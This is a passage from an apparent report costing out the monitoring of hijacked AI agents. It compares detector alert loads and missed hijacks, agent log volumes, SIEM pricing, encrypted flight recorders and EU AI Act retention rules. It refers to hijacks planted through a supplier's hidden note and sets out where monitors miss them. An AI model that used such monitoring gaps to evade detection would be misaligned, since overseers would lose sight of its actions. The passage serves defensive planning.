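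| Detector | False alerts a day | Analyst hours a day | Hijacks missed a year, of 10 | Analyst cost per hijack found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence of tools | 45 | 7.5 | 3.2 | $24,000 |
| Tool counts | 192 | 32 | 2.3 | $91,000 |
| AlignmentCheck, higher threshold | 173 | 29 | 2.3 | $82,000 |
| AlignmentCheck, as released | 221 | 37 | 1.5 | $95,000 |
| Rule joining three logs | 1 | 0.2 | 2.3 | $500 |

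Moving AlignmentCheck from the higher threshold to its released setting adds 48 alerts and eight hours of work a day. The company finds about 0.8 more hijacks a year as a result, at roughly $225,000 each. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, the same change would let it find 1.6 more hijacks a day, at about $300 each. A company therefore needs some estimate of how often attackers succeed to choose a sensible threshold.

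In the rough model, a hijack with continuing losses costs $48,000 if containment takes 24 hours. Investigating every alert from the tool-count detector would cost nearly twice that for each hijack found. If triage took two minutes per alert, the cost per hijack found would fall to about $18,000. If it took 30 minutes, the cost would be triple the original estimate.

### How much an agent writes down

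The amount of data per session varies far more than the price of storing it. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) reports that a typical agent run produces tens to a few hundred spans, with 64 in a representative run. Each record is small if it leaves out the text. *CascadeLedger* (2026), a study of systems that pass a request between several language models, measured about 270 bytes per event. Agent records need more fields, so this budget allows 1,000 bytes for each of the 64 spans, or 64 KB per session.

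Full content is much larger, by an amount that depends on the software. In *The Hidden Footprint*, Yu, Gui and colleagues (2026) measured how much data eight agent frameworks left on disk after answering questions about ten documents. One framework kept nothing, and the others kept 0.32 to 5.10 MB per task. Among the frameworks that answered every question correctly, the largest amount was almost 16 times the smallest.

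Much of the difference comes from repeated copies. Some frameworks save the whole conversation again after each step, so storage grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. In a test where the agent reread a 2 KB file 200 times, one such framework stored 323 MB. Yu and colleagues kept only one copy of each identical piece, which made the stored data 4.8 to 32.7 times smaller, and they could still reconstruct the conversations as completely as before. A company can avoid most of the waste by having the harness export only what is new at each step.

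In a supply-chain quoting system in real use, the median task left 715 KB of data, but a tenth of tasks left more than about 81 MB. The system's operator reported that it had accumulated 56 GB over roughly 1,000 rounds of work, an average of 56 MB per round. A budget based on the median task would be far too low.

### The SIEM bill

Microsoft charges for its Sentinel SIEM mainly by the gigabyte. UnderDefense lists the prices for the eastern United States as of 20 October 2026. The analytics tier, where alert rules run, costs $4.30 per GB. The data lake tier costs $0.15 per GB for ingestion and processing together, but alert rules don't run on data held only there. For 30 days of 1,000 sessions, the bill is:

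| Data per session | Monthly volume | Analytics tier | Data lake tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata only, 64 KB | 1.9 GB | $8 | $0.30 |
| Full content, production median, 715 KB | 21 GB | $92 | $3 |
| Full content, largest framework in the test, 5.1 MB | 153 GB | $658 | $23 |
| Everything kept, production average, 56 MB | 1,680 GB | $7,224 | $252 |

The last three rows include checkpoints and debugging files that a company doesn't need to send to a SIEM, so they probably overstate the bill. A promotional plan for 50 GB a day would reduce the largest figure to about $5,400.

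An investigator with only metadata wouldn't have the recipient, the attachment or the supplier's hidden note. The company couldn't tell suppliers what it had lost or search other sessions for the same instruction, and the rule that joins three logs couldn't run.

*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) suggests logging hashes of a tool's inputs and outputs instead of the content. If the company still has october-invoices.csv, a matching hash proves that the agent sent that exact file. But the company cannot use a hash to recover a file that the agent made and then deleted, or the text of a planted note.

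A better compromise is to use both tiers, since the data lake is cheaper. The company can send the analytics tier only metadata and the few fields its rules use, such as the recipient, message ID, document number and file hash, and send the full content to the data lake. Even at 56 MB a session, this costs about $260 a month. The investigator still has all the data but works somewhat more slowly.

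### The monthly budget

| Item | Cheaper choice | Dearer choice |
|---|---|---|
| Reading approval requests | $815 (short description) | $1,660 (ledger) |
| Sorting out refused legitimate actions | $2,500 | $4,250 |
| People held up by waiting agents | $4,500 | $4,500 |
| Automatic reviewer | $15 (the 100 held requests) | $3,040 (20 calls a session) |
| Analysts | $300 (rule joining three logs) | $51,900 (AlignmentCheck, higher threshold) |
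| Log ingestion | $260 (split between tiers) | $7,224 (everything in the analytics tier) |
| Total | $8,390 | $72,574 |

Labour is the largest cost in both columns, and analysts account for most of the difference between them. In the rough model, the ten hijacks would cause $480,000 a year in continuing losses if there were no gate and containment came after 24 hours. The cheaper choices cost about $101,000 a year, so they would have to prevent about a fifth of those losses to pay for themselves. The more expensive choices cost about $871,000 a year and would lose money even if they prevented all of them. Some of the more expensive items may still be worth buying separately, such as the ledger, which costs little compared with a single irreversible loss.

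### The log as a target

Logging full content also creates a security risk, on top of the cost of storage. An accounts agent's prompts and tool results hold suppliers' bank details, employees' names, contract terms and sometimes passwords. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that agent systems attract attackers because they gather prompts, company data and access keys in one place. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) makes the same point about complete logs, which can contain the whole task, retrieved personal data and details from the agent's access tokens. An attacker who broke into the log store could get every supplier's invoices without hijacking the agent.

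*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a way to keep the content of events while limiting who can read it. The main log holds only metadata and hashes. The recorder encrypts each event's content with its own key and stores the encrypted content separately. An auditor who needs three events out of a thousand receives three keys, which don't decrypt the rest. However, the software derives those keys from a shared key for each batch, so anyone who obtains the batch key can read the whole batch.

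In its full configuration, the recorder adds 512 bytes and about 48 millionths of a second per event. It also publishes a fingerprint of each batch on a public blockchain, so outsiders can check the log without trusting the company. That would cost this company about $44 a month at the reported $2.30 per 100,000 events, more than five times the price of ingesting the metadata. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider ordinary write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. The blockchain is for disputes between organisations that haven't agreed on a neutral record-keeper.

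### Log-keeping under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires log-keeping for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. An agent that matches supplier invoices is probably not high-risk, but one that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness generally is.

- Article 12 requires that a high-risk system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime. The records must help to identify situations in which the system presents a risk, and support monitoring after it goes on sale.
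- Article 19 requires the provider, the organisation that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to keep the logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months.
- Article 26 puts the same six-month minimum on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, for the logs under its control.

Other EU or national law can change these periods, data protection law in particular.

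Under the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit were to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in products already covered by EU safety law on 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. A company that may be covered should check the current consolidated text, because the original dates may no longer apply.

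Six months of storage is cheap. Microsoft assumes 6:1 compression when it bills for data lake storage. At UnderDefense's listed price of $0.026 per GB a month, keeping six months of 56 MB sessions would cost about $44 a month.

Deciding how much of the content to keep for that long is harder. For most high-risk systems, Article 12 describes what the logs must make possible but doesn't list prompts or tool results as required. A company might therefore keep metadata for six months and delete the full text after 30 days, leaving less personal data to steal. But hijacks can stay hidden for more than 30 days, and Anthropic needed old transcripts in August to find a test incident from January.
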